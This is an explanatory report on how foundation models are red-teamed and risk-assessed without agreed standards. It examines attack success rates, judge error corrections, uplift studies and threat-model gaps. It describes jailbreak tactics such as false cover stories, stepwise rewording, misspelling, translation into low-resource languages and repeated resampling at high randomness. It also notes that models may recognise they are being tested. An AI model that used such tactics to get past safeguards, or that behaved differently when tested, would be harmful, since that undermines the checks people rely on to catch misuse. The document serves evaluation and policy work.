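# Risk assessment and internal red-teaming of foundation models without recognised standards

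## What are red-teaming and risk assessment, and which standards are missing?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or its customers adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. EU law calls them "general-purpose AI models". Because one model can answer customers' questions, write software and tutor schoolchildren, nobody can list in advance every use people will try, and some people will try to do harm. Governments have begun to ask developers to look for that harm before release through two connected practices, risk assessment and red-teaming. Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Red-teaming means structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful behaviour or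 weaknesses in the model. It is called internal red-teaming when the developer's own staff, or contractors it directs, play the adversary.

A law can easily require red-teaming and risk assessment, but defining what counts as having done them is much harder. This is because no standards body or regulator has published an agreed method for attacking a foundation model, a threshold for an acceptable result, or a list of people qualified to run the test.

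### The same worry, tested in different ways

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and worries that it will help a fraudster write messages that trick elderly people into giving away their bank details.

The easiest check to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that stays the same for every model. The company might collect 500 requests for help with fraud, feed them in, and have a program count the refusals. If its chatbot refuses 490 and a rival's refuses 430, the two scores can be compared directly. But a real fraudster keeps trying after a refusal, and a red-teamer imitates this. She claims to train bank staff and to need sample scams. She asks for a harmless letter from a bank and has the chatbot change it one line at a time. She misspells the words that seem to trigger the refusal, or switches to Portuguese. Each attempt builds on the last answer. Ofcom's *Red Teaming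 for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, divides such an exercise into four steps: set up the team and its objectives, write attacks and enter them into the model, work out which of them produced harmful output, and act on the findings, perhaps publishing them. Ofcom found that when two teams attack two models in different ways, their results are hard to compare.

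Benchmarks and red-teaming are both evaluations, the general word for tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In an uplift study, another kind of evaluation, the company would give the same scam-writing task to two groups of volunteers, one with the chatbot and one with only a search engine, and compare how well they did.

An auditor, by contrast, may never prompt the model. She asks for the test plan, checks that the company ran the tests it had promised, and looks for evidence that someone with the power to delay the release read the results. A company whose chatbot writes convincing scams can still pass an audit if it had promised only to test for them.

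### From a finding to a decision

The risk assessment can draw on all of these. The assessor lists possible harms and writes a threat model for each, describing who might cause it and with what skill, access and resources. Here that could be a lone fraudster with a free account, an evening to spare and no technical training. The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity, and finally the company decides whether to release the chatbot, add safeguards first, or hold it back. If the company adds safeguards, it has to test again, because the earlier tests didn't cover the version it will release.

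For fraud, the estimate could take the form of a simple product:

extra losses = fraudsters who try × share who get usable help × extra victims per helped fraudster × loss per victim

To use invented figures, if 10,000 fraudsters try the chatbot, 20 per cent get usable help, and each of those finds three extra victims who lose £2,000 apiece, the extra loss is £12 million. Red-teaming helps estimate the share who get usable help, because it can show that a way past the safeguards exists and roughly how much effort it takes. The estimate is still loose, since testers are not a random sample of fraudsters and their success rates depend heavily on how they count. The other figures have to come from crime statistics, uplift studies and reports from users after release. If scam templates from the web already work just as well, the chatbot brings no extra victims and the extra loss is zero, even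 if its safeguards are easy to get past.

Red-teaming can also help at the start, when testers find by chance a harm that nobody had listed, though it is doubtful how often this happens. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held in September 2023 to inform the UK government. Participants thought the method useful for assessing known risks, and named unknown and chronic risks as its main blind spots. They also concluded that any mandate should address risk management as a whole rather than centre on red-teaming. That is the opinion of one workshop, but the product above supports it, because a developer that hands over only its red-team results has supplied one of the four factors.

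### Where the term comes from

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. In American exercises during the Cold War, a "red" team played the Soviet side and tried to defeat the plans of its own colleagues. Computer security adopted the practice from the 1970s, when "tiger teams" tried to break into military computer systems at the owner's request. Companies later hired red teams to attack their networks. The result of such an attack is usually clear, such as whether the team obtained the administrator's password, and a repair closes the particular hole it found. Results are less clear for a language model, because somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count. Repairs are also less complete, because training a model to refuse one wording of a request may leave many others that still work.

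AI laboratories were using the term by about 2022, and it entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's executive order on AI. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. The flaws it listed included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. This definition is broad enough to cover most of the testing a careful company would do anyway. It lost its force when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

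### Four things a mature standard supplies

Car safety regulation shows what red-teaming lacks. UN Regulation No. 94, on frontal collisions, defines its terms and specifies a crash into a deformable barrier at 56 kilometres an hour, with instrumented dummies in the front seats. It caps a head-injury score, calculated from the dummies' sensors, at 1,000. National authorities designate the technical services that may run the test. A manufacturer and a regulator who disagree about a car can therefore use a shared vocabulary, a test method, a pass mark and accredited testers to settle the matter. At the end of 2026, red-teaming of foundation models has drafts of a vocabulary and the beginnings of a method, but no pass mark or accredited testers.

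**Vocabulary.** On 9 November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST (2026) classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on agents, which are AI systems that act through tools. Comments are open until 18 December. NIST's newest drafts also use "SI", for super intelligence, where older ones used "AI".

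More common words cause more trouble. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its glossary defines an "evaluation" as a set of tasks for a model, but according to a footnote, others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. A law that required "an evaluation" could therefore mean one set of questions or a year-long testing programme. Ofcom would call the 500 fraud requests a benchmark, whereas the international network groups automated refusal tests with red-teaming.

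**Test method.** The most developed work concerns benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The draft contains voluntary practices for choosing and running a benchmark, and for analysing and reporting the results. It covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton comment on the draft, urged NIST to treat a model's reliability as a separate objective because accuracy alone is not enough. Comments closed in March, and the international network was still citing the draft in July. A companion document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a better statistical model can often estimate the uncertainty of a score more precisely.

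The network's guidance gives more practical detail. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance should divide the test items into three sets: two to five items for exploring, roughly 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final run, kept unseen until then. Otherwise the evaluator ends up tuning the prompts to the items used in the final run. Where one AI model grades another's answers, evaluators should check a sample of the grades against human judgement. They should also keep full logs, report the uncertainty of each result, and record any sign that the model recognised it was being tested.

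A red team could borrow much of this, but the network deliberately left red-teaming out. It also left out evaluations of agents, uplift studies, assessments that need a domain expert, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions cover nearly everything the company with the chatbot wanted to know. The remaining guidance is about measuring how good the model is at a task, such as writing persuasive letters. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that coordinates the network, promised further work, with particular attention to agents, in its announcement *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In February the institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed as unsettled the more basic question of whether an evaluation should rest on a "risk model",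 an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm.

Drafts from NIST cover some of the gaps. NIST opened a first draft on uplift studies for comment on 24 November, with a deadline in February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Its second draft on misuse of foundation models was open for comment until March 2025 (*Guidelines*, 2024).

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write most technical standards for computing, registered a project for a red-teaming standard on 15 April 2025, as part 7 of a series on testing AI. It is planned to cover terminology, the choice of attacks, planning, execution and reporting for all types of AI system. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, which means that a new project has entered the work programme. Germany's standards body, DIN, follows the project through a national committee, and its *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*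 entry also carries the code for an approved work item. The document will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when experts are not ready to agree on a full international standard. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that Singapore has proposed another part, on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative systems. ISO lists a working-group draft of that part, also at stage 20.00. The part already on sale is ISO's (2025) general overview, which applies older software-testing standards to AI systems.

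The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills a small part of the gap in standards by setting criteria for judging a test once somebody has designed it. The network notes that the code requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

There is no standard **pass mark**. Ofcom cited the lack of industry standards as one reason evaluators struggle to know what "good" looks like, and neither NIST nor the network has since proposed a threshold. Developers write their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. A regulator can hold a company to its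 framework, but only to the standard the company chose.

**Accredited testers.** An outside body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. *ISO 42001 helps organisations prepare for the realities of AI governance* (Boyes, 2026), a promotional article from a Johannesburg security firm, describes the standard as a framework for assessing risk, defining responsibility and keeping the use of AI under control. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so a customer can learn from it that someone is responsible for assessing fraud risk, but not whether the chatbot writes scams. NIST's voluntary risk management framework, for which NIST (2026) released a draft successor in December, also applies to the organisation.

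ISO is drafting a framework, ISO/IEC 42007, for schemes that would certify AI systems themselves, and the draft is now out for comment among its members. It would guide people who want to set up such a scheme, so the schemes would come later and the accredited testers later still. Meanwhile, NIST has started to test models itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the institute would use its own data to grade performance in selected areas. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) added that developers cannot see the data beforehand and that the programme begins with models that handle images and text. This testing is independent, but it measures performance, and a model that performs well may still be vulnerable to attack.

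### Asking before the gaps close

Models are advancing while the standards are still being drafted. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that recent progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". The institute, which has tested leading models for three years, added that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A red-team exercise in the last weeks before release may therefore come too late for some of them. The institute proposes to work out best practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

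Most industries followed that order, with practice first, then standards and perhaps then law. The process takes years, and a few jurisdictions have already begun to turn voluntary practices into legal duties. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

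The 2023 executive order required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, and required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of tests based on them. Until the guidelines existed, developers were to report whatever red-teaming they had done on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons. Three years later, there is still no recognised standard, so regulators can only ask developers to report whatever red-teaming they have done on specified dangers.

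## What does an attack success rate measure?

When developers report red-teaming results, they often give a single percentage, the attack success rate. It resembles the injury score from a crash test, and a lawmaker could easily set a limit on it as a pass mark. The usefulness of that limit would depend on how the developer measured the rate.

### From goals to a percentage

Suppose the company from the previous section tests its chatbot for help with fraud. Its team first writes 100 goals a fraudster might have, such as getting a text message that impersonates a bank. The team then turns each goal into ten attacks by rewording the request, translating it or adding a cover story. (Researchers call an attack that gets past a model's safeguards a jailbreak.) The team enters all 1,000 attacks, and a judge marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge is usually a program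 because human reading is slow and expensive. Finally, the team combines the marks into one figure, a step called aggregation.

Suppose the judge marks 60 answers as successes, which come from 25 of the goals, and one of those goals succeeded on all ten tries. The company could report 6 per cent (the share of answers), 25 per cent (the share of goals that succeeded at least once) or 1 per cent (the share that succeeded every time). "Attack success rate" usually means a share of goals, and researchers often count a goal after a single success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if every try succeeds, which picks out attacks that work reliably. The sensible choice depends on the fraudster's situation. A fraudster who can keep trying for free needs only one success, but if the company closes the account after the first suspicious request, the attack has to work on the first try.

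*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by six Microsoft researchers, treats the rate as an estimate, much like the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors count survivors among a few hundred patients to learn about patients outside the trial. Red-teamers likewise try 100 goals to learn about all the goals that fraudsters might bring, so they have to define the success rate across all those goals before they can estimate it. The definition needs a criterion for which answers count as harmful, a description of the goals and how common each one is, and conditions such as the attacker's access and resources. Together with the aggregation rule, these define the probability to be estimated, α.

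Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare two attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the probabilities the rates estimate be worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to be a sound estimate of its own probability. A larger test fixes neither failure, because it reduces only sampling error, and these failures come from how the probability is defined or measured.

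### One try or several hundred

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so a fraudster who meets a refusal can send the same request again and may get a different answer. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1 per cent with one try, about 60 per cent with 90 tries and 98 per cent with 392, although the model is equally safe in all three cases.

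The number 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who tested a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The attack left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. For each request, they took eight answers at each of 49 settings and had a scoring program choose the most harmful of the 392. For an older attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, they took one answer per request. The new attack scored 0.89 and the old one 0.31, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues reject this as a failure of conceptual coherence, because one attack had 392 chances and the other had one. They suggest that a fairer test would give the older attack 392 chances too, using 392 of the 500 strings it had produced during its search.

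They also repeated the experiment with 49 answers from every setting. The single-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. It rose because more requests had a small chance of success where they had previously had almost none, not because the average answer had become more harmful.

Suppose 100 requests have an average success probability of 1 per cent per try. If every request has a 1 per cent chance, about 98 of them will have succeeded at least once after 392 tries each. In the extreme case where one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the count is still one. A company therefore can't work out the risk from persistent attackers by putting its average rate into the formula above, because it also needs to know how the chances vary between requests.

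Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation from a modest number of tries. They fit a standard curve, the beta distribution, to the success probabilities of individual requests. The fit yields a number, here called a, that governs how fast the remaining goals fall:

rate at N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n tries) × (n/N)^a

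If 60 per cent of goals succeed within 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 84 per cent should succeed within 1,000. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fit holds only for the attack, model, judge and requests used to produce it. Within those limits, a regulator could ask for an estimated rate at 1,000 tries without requiring the developer to run them all. The estimate would be worth requesting because the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Of two attacks on the model GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate at one try had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

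Repeating a plain request can succeed nearly as often as using an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from a study that had compared 17 attacks, and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat with the randomness of its answers set very high. For 83 per cent of the requests, the judge marked at least one answer as a success. In the original study, which used a different judge, the best of the 17 attacks scored 88 per cent on that model and most of the others scored less than 60. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary randomness setting. They sent 50 plain requests to the same model and, according to the strictest of their judges on this test, none succeeded on a single try but half succeeded within 100 tries.

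Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages don't show how safe current chatbots are. But a tester who tries an attack 50 times should still try the plain request 50 times too, and attribute only the difference in success rate to the attack.

A law that required single-try rates would avoid the confusion but miss much of the risk. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that attacks which often fail on a single try can approach a 100 per cent success rate when repeated, and that some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day. Nguyen and colleagues favour a curve that shows the success rate at each number of tries. In their tests on one model, one attack went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 behind when the number and arrangement of tries changed.

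### Goals that are harmless and judges that err

Even when everyone agrees on the number of tries, an attack success rate can be an invalid measure, and one reason is that the requests may not be harmful. Each of the 160 requests was meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, yet the list includes "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable requests. A high success rate on such a list means mainly that the model answers ordinary questions. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing rates between kinds of harm, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may look weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content requests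 were easier to get past it.

The judge can distort the rate far more. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three small models. One judge, a program that counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 96.0 per cent. Another, an AI model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing, gave 2.7 per cent. Much of the gap arose because many answers only translated the request back into English. The researchers found 31 such answers among the 50 final answers they read from one of the models.

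A short formula gives the effect of a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it also marks as successes. With one try per goal, a team should expect to report

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

| True rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Expected rate | Marked successes that are false |
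|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 85% |

The top two rows follow an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one judge marks the answers of two equally unsafe models. It marks 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one model's measured attack success rate is 14 percentage points higher. In the bottom row, only 1 per cent of answers are real successes, and the judge's mistakes about the other 99 per cent outnumber them. A developer with good safeguards will usually be in this position.

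Changing the judge can reverse which of two models has the higher attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT scored it at 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

Researchers disagree about how good the available judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six widely used judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Its verdicts matched the human labels for 92.3 per cent of one set and 95.2 per cent of the other, with false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 per cent. A weaker judge matched the labels for 85.5 per cent of the second set, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successful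 attacks were not.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, across five attacks and four models, and found that their accuracy was close to chance. The sample included only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so it left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. This explains part of the gap with Mu, but the result still matters because a reported success rate is made up of answers marked as harmful. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the model, and on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of judges can't replace human labels.

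More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly marks 1 per cent of failed answers as successes will record a false success for 39.5 per cent of goals over 50 independent tries. At 3.9 per cent, the lowest false positive rate in Mu's comparison, the same calculation gives 86 per cent. These figures are rough because real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but the audit found the same effect in practice. In one of its comparisons, an attack that relies on thousands of tries had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false successes.

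### Correcting for the judge

A team that knows its judge's error rates can turn the formula round:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both of the top two rows of the table, as it should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the correction from a 1978 method for imperfect screening tests and adds a confidence interval. To estimate the error rates, the team has people label a sample of answers and compares their labels with the judge's.

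The correction needs a judge that does better than chance, because it divides by the difference between the TPR and FPR, which is otherwise close to zero. The judge must also make mistakes at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the real test. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate holds even if the two sets contain different shares of harmful answers. But the audit found that error rates change when the attack or the model changes, so a team that checks its judge on last year's attacks may be using the wrong rates to correct its results.

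When the true rate is low, a small error in the FPR can greatly change the corrected rate. In the bottom row of the table, the expected rate before rounding is 5.85 per cent, and the correction returns 1 per cent. If the team had estimated the FPR at 4 per cent when it was really 5, the correction would return 2.2 per cent, more than double the true rate. If it had estimated 6 per cent, the result would be below zero. To estimate the FPR to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need people to label about 1,800 failed answers. The formula also applies only to a rate based on single tries. For the rate of at least one success in 50 tries, the team would need to check the whole procedure, because the errors accumulate.

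### What people could do without the model

Suppose the company has done all this well and knows that a quarter of its fraud goals yield a real scam message. In the product from the previous section, that figure helps to estimate the share of fraudsters who get usable help, but not how many extra victims each one finds. Judges assess text, which may read as harmful but be of little use. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to look for an intention to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

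Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for measuring "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. To the usual comparison of people with and without the model they add a third condition, in which the model attempts the task alone. The main result is a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

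A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with the model. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. The model-alone condition shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output.

A model with a higher attack success rate can provide less uplift. The scam chatbot could have a high rate and no uplift, while a model that produces a working step towards a biological weapon on 2 per cent of tries may add a great deal of harm. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues observe that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what people could do without the model, and red-teaming exercises usually end once the model produces the harmful text.

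Large uplift studies can take months. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to commit fraud, so they use harmless stand-in tasks, and results on these may be poor predictors of results on the real ones. The result also depends on the baseline, since a control group without web access would make almost any chatbot look dangerous. The ratio also doesn't show how many successes were added. A rise from one success in 1,000 attempts to five gives U = 5, while a rise from 200 to 600 gives only U = 3 despite adding a hundred times as many successes.

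### When one failure is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues restrict their argument to red-teaming that produces rates for comparison. Much red-teaming instead aims to show that a failure is possible, which they describe as a type of "existence proof". If a tester gets the chatbot to produce a complete and convincing scam, and a competent person confirms it, the company has found a weakness it can work on, even without a rate. For a severe enough harm, one confirmed answer could justify delaying a release. A test without a confirmed failure is much weaker evidence, in part because testers tend to find what they are instructed to look for.

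### What a legal pass mark would have to settle

A pass mark does need a rate. Suppose a law allowed at most 1 per cent of attacks on a model to succeed, much as China already sets refusal percentages. A model on which 1 per cent of tries succeed would pass if the developer tried each goal once, but would score 98 per cent if the developer tried each goal 392 times, counting any success. A developer whose model failed on 10 of 100 goals could add 900 that the model always refuses and report 1 per cent. The choice of judge matters as much. With the judge in the bottom row of the table, a model on which no attack succeeded would score 5 per cent and fail. With a judge that made no false alarms but missed half the real successes, a model with a true rate of 2 per cent would pass.

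Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how to test a model against a fixed limit when the judge is imperfect. They begin by converting the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judge's rate:

adjusted limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × legal limit

For the judge in the bottom row, the 1 per cent limit becomes 5.85 per cent. They then lower the adjusted limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. By their formula, if the judge marks 10,000 answers and people have labelled 500 harmless ones to check it, the limit drops to about 4.2 per cent, which even a flawless model would exceed. People would have to label roughly 2,200 harmless answers before such a model had an even chance of passing. Without an automatic judge, people who read 299 randomly chosen answers and found none harmful could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below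 1 per cent. An automatic judge may therefore save no expert time when failures are rare.

Until a recognised test method exists, a law can require developers to state the goals, the number of tries, the aggregation rule and the judge's permitted error beside every rate they report. It can also require them to keep these choices the same, and to recheck the judge, when they compare a model before and after a new safeguard. Fixing the choices in the statute would close these gaps but be less useful, because legislators would have to write a separate test method for each danger and the result would still not measure uplift. A confirmed severe failure should trigger action whatever the rate.

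## Why can a test that finds nothing still miss a danger?

Red teams often find no severe failures, and the company must then decide how much that result should reassure it. The answer depends partly on how many attempts the testers made, and partly on what they looked for, whom they imitated, how hard they pushed the model and whether the model detected that it was being tested.

### What 300 clean tries rule out

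The earlier formula for repeated tries also gives the chance that n independent tries all fail, (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p, the success rate per try, at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 300 attempts at fraud all fail, the bound on the success rate is 1 per cent, about the same as for the 299 clean answers in the previous section. If fraudsters send the chatbot 100,000 requests a month, a rate just under 1 per cent would still give them nearly 1,000 usable scams.

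Ruling out rarer failures takes much more work. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tries without a failure, and an expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need 2,500 hours to read them, more than a year of full-time work. Even a rate of one in 10,000 may be too high for a harm as grave as help with a biological weapon.

The bound also assumes that each attempt adds new information. If the 300 attempts are 30 goals in ten wordings each, and the ten wordings always fail or succeed together, the team has only 30 independent results and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. If the judge also misses half the real successes, the bound doubles to about 20 per cent.

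Most importantly, the formula applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. Red-teamers pick the attacks they expect to work, rather than a random sample of those that fraudsters will use. If they are better than the fraudsters at picking attacks that work, the true risk is probably lower than the bound. If they are worse, or have the wrong kind of fraudster in mind, the company can learn very little from the bound, and more tries of the same kind won't help.

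### Instructions shape the findings

Before a red team starts, it needs instructions on what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much these instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length, the range of harms and the expertise the testers needed. One exercise asked people only to "make the AI behave badly", while another named a risk area and divided it into subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

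In an experiment, they then took the instructions from five real exercises, run by organisations that included Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, and had an AI model rewrite each for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. Each version came at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making one particular poison. A single AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Some answers were unusable, and a judge program classified the remaining 20,812.

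| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk described broadly / in some detail / narrowly | 0.183 / 0.161 / 0.173 |
| Short / medium / long | 0.180 / 0.149 / 0.192 |
| With examples / without | 0.217 / 0.144 |
| With definitions of harm / without | 0.151 / 0.187 |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples gave the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas formal definitions may have triggered refusals. If that is right, a regulator who requires precise definitions of harm in the testers' instructions could get fewer findings.

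Narrower instructions also lowered the success rate in some cases and raised it in others, which the averages don't show. On GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 0.139 with the broadest instructions to 0.053 with the narrowest, because naming a well-known danger tended to trigger the model's safeguards. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions had the highest success rate across the five models, at 0.227. A team told to test one well-known danger might therefore see almost nothing but refusals and miss less well-known harms that the same model would help with.

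The kind of harm named in the instructions affected an attack's odds of success nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change of harm shifted the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17 per cent, these shifts would raise it to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. Both shifts are modest, and all the factors in the statistical analysis together explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. But they are large enough to account for a gap of a few percentage points between two developers' reports.

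The evidence is better for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues assigned themselves, than for those of the length of the instructions and the presence of examples or definitions, which they only observed. The examples and definitions came with the five original exercises, so their apparent effects may be due to something else about those exercises. A single judge classified every answer. The attackers were programs, so human teams may respond differently. The main patterns still held when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target.

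One of their conclusions would stand even if all these numbers were wrong: "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

### Users whom nobody imagined

People who write a threat model tend to imagine attackers from their own surroundings. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that gets the system. The chatbot company might test for fraud in English, against British banks, and then sell its product in Lagos and Manila.

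Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, by sending it the same 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A classifier program found no unsafe answers in English, which by the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 4 per cent. Across the other five languages, it marked 35 of 375 answers (9.3 per cent) as unsafe. The 4 per cent limit was calculated correctly, but it applied only to requests in English.

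The exact figure deserves little weight. The 375 prompts are translations of the same 75 requests, so they are less independent than Gaikwad's significance test assumes, and no native speaker checked the classifier's labels. The rate for one group of Yoruba prompts, 24 per cent, is based on six answers. Gaikwad expects the true rates to be higher, because prompts written by local people tend to get past safeguards more often than machine translations do. Classifier errors could make the measured rates too high or too low. Gaikwad presents the experiment, which takes about two hours on a laptop, as an existence proof.

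Other fields have made the same mistake. For about two decades, cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. Then Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and exploited human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on light-skinned people. The devices were later found to read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In Gaikwad's account, outsiders with different knowledge found these problems, and running the existing tests more thoroughly would not have found them.

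Gaikwad argues that automated red-teaming can't close the gap either, because a program searches only for the harms on the list it is given. This is the weakest part of the argument, since a company could ask a capable model to propose additions to the list. Gaikwad describes an experiment that could refute the claim, comparing such programs with evaluators who know the local context, but has not run it. User reports after release can fill some gaps, but incident databases draw mostly on English-language news and so under-record harm elsewhere.

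Some of the people red teams leave out are ordinary users. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets. They concluded that the practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, a red team that plays only fraudsters will miss the case where a worried pensioner pastes in a suspicious message and the chatbot tells her it is genuine.

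### Weak tests and weak models

A model that fails at a harmful task in a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Researchers call the second case under-elicitation. A model can give vague answers to vague prompts but do much better with a detailed brief. It also needs a way to run code to find and correct the errors in a program it writes. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Those steps take computing time, so a test that tightly limits it may understate what a patient user could get.

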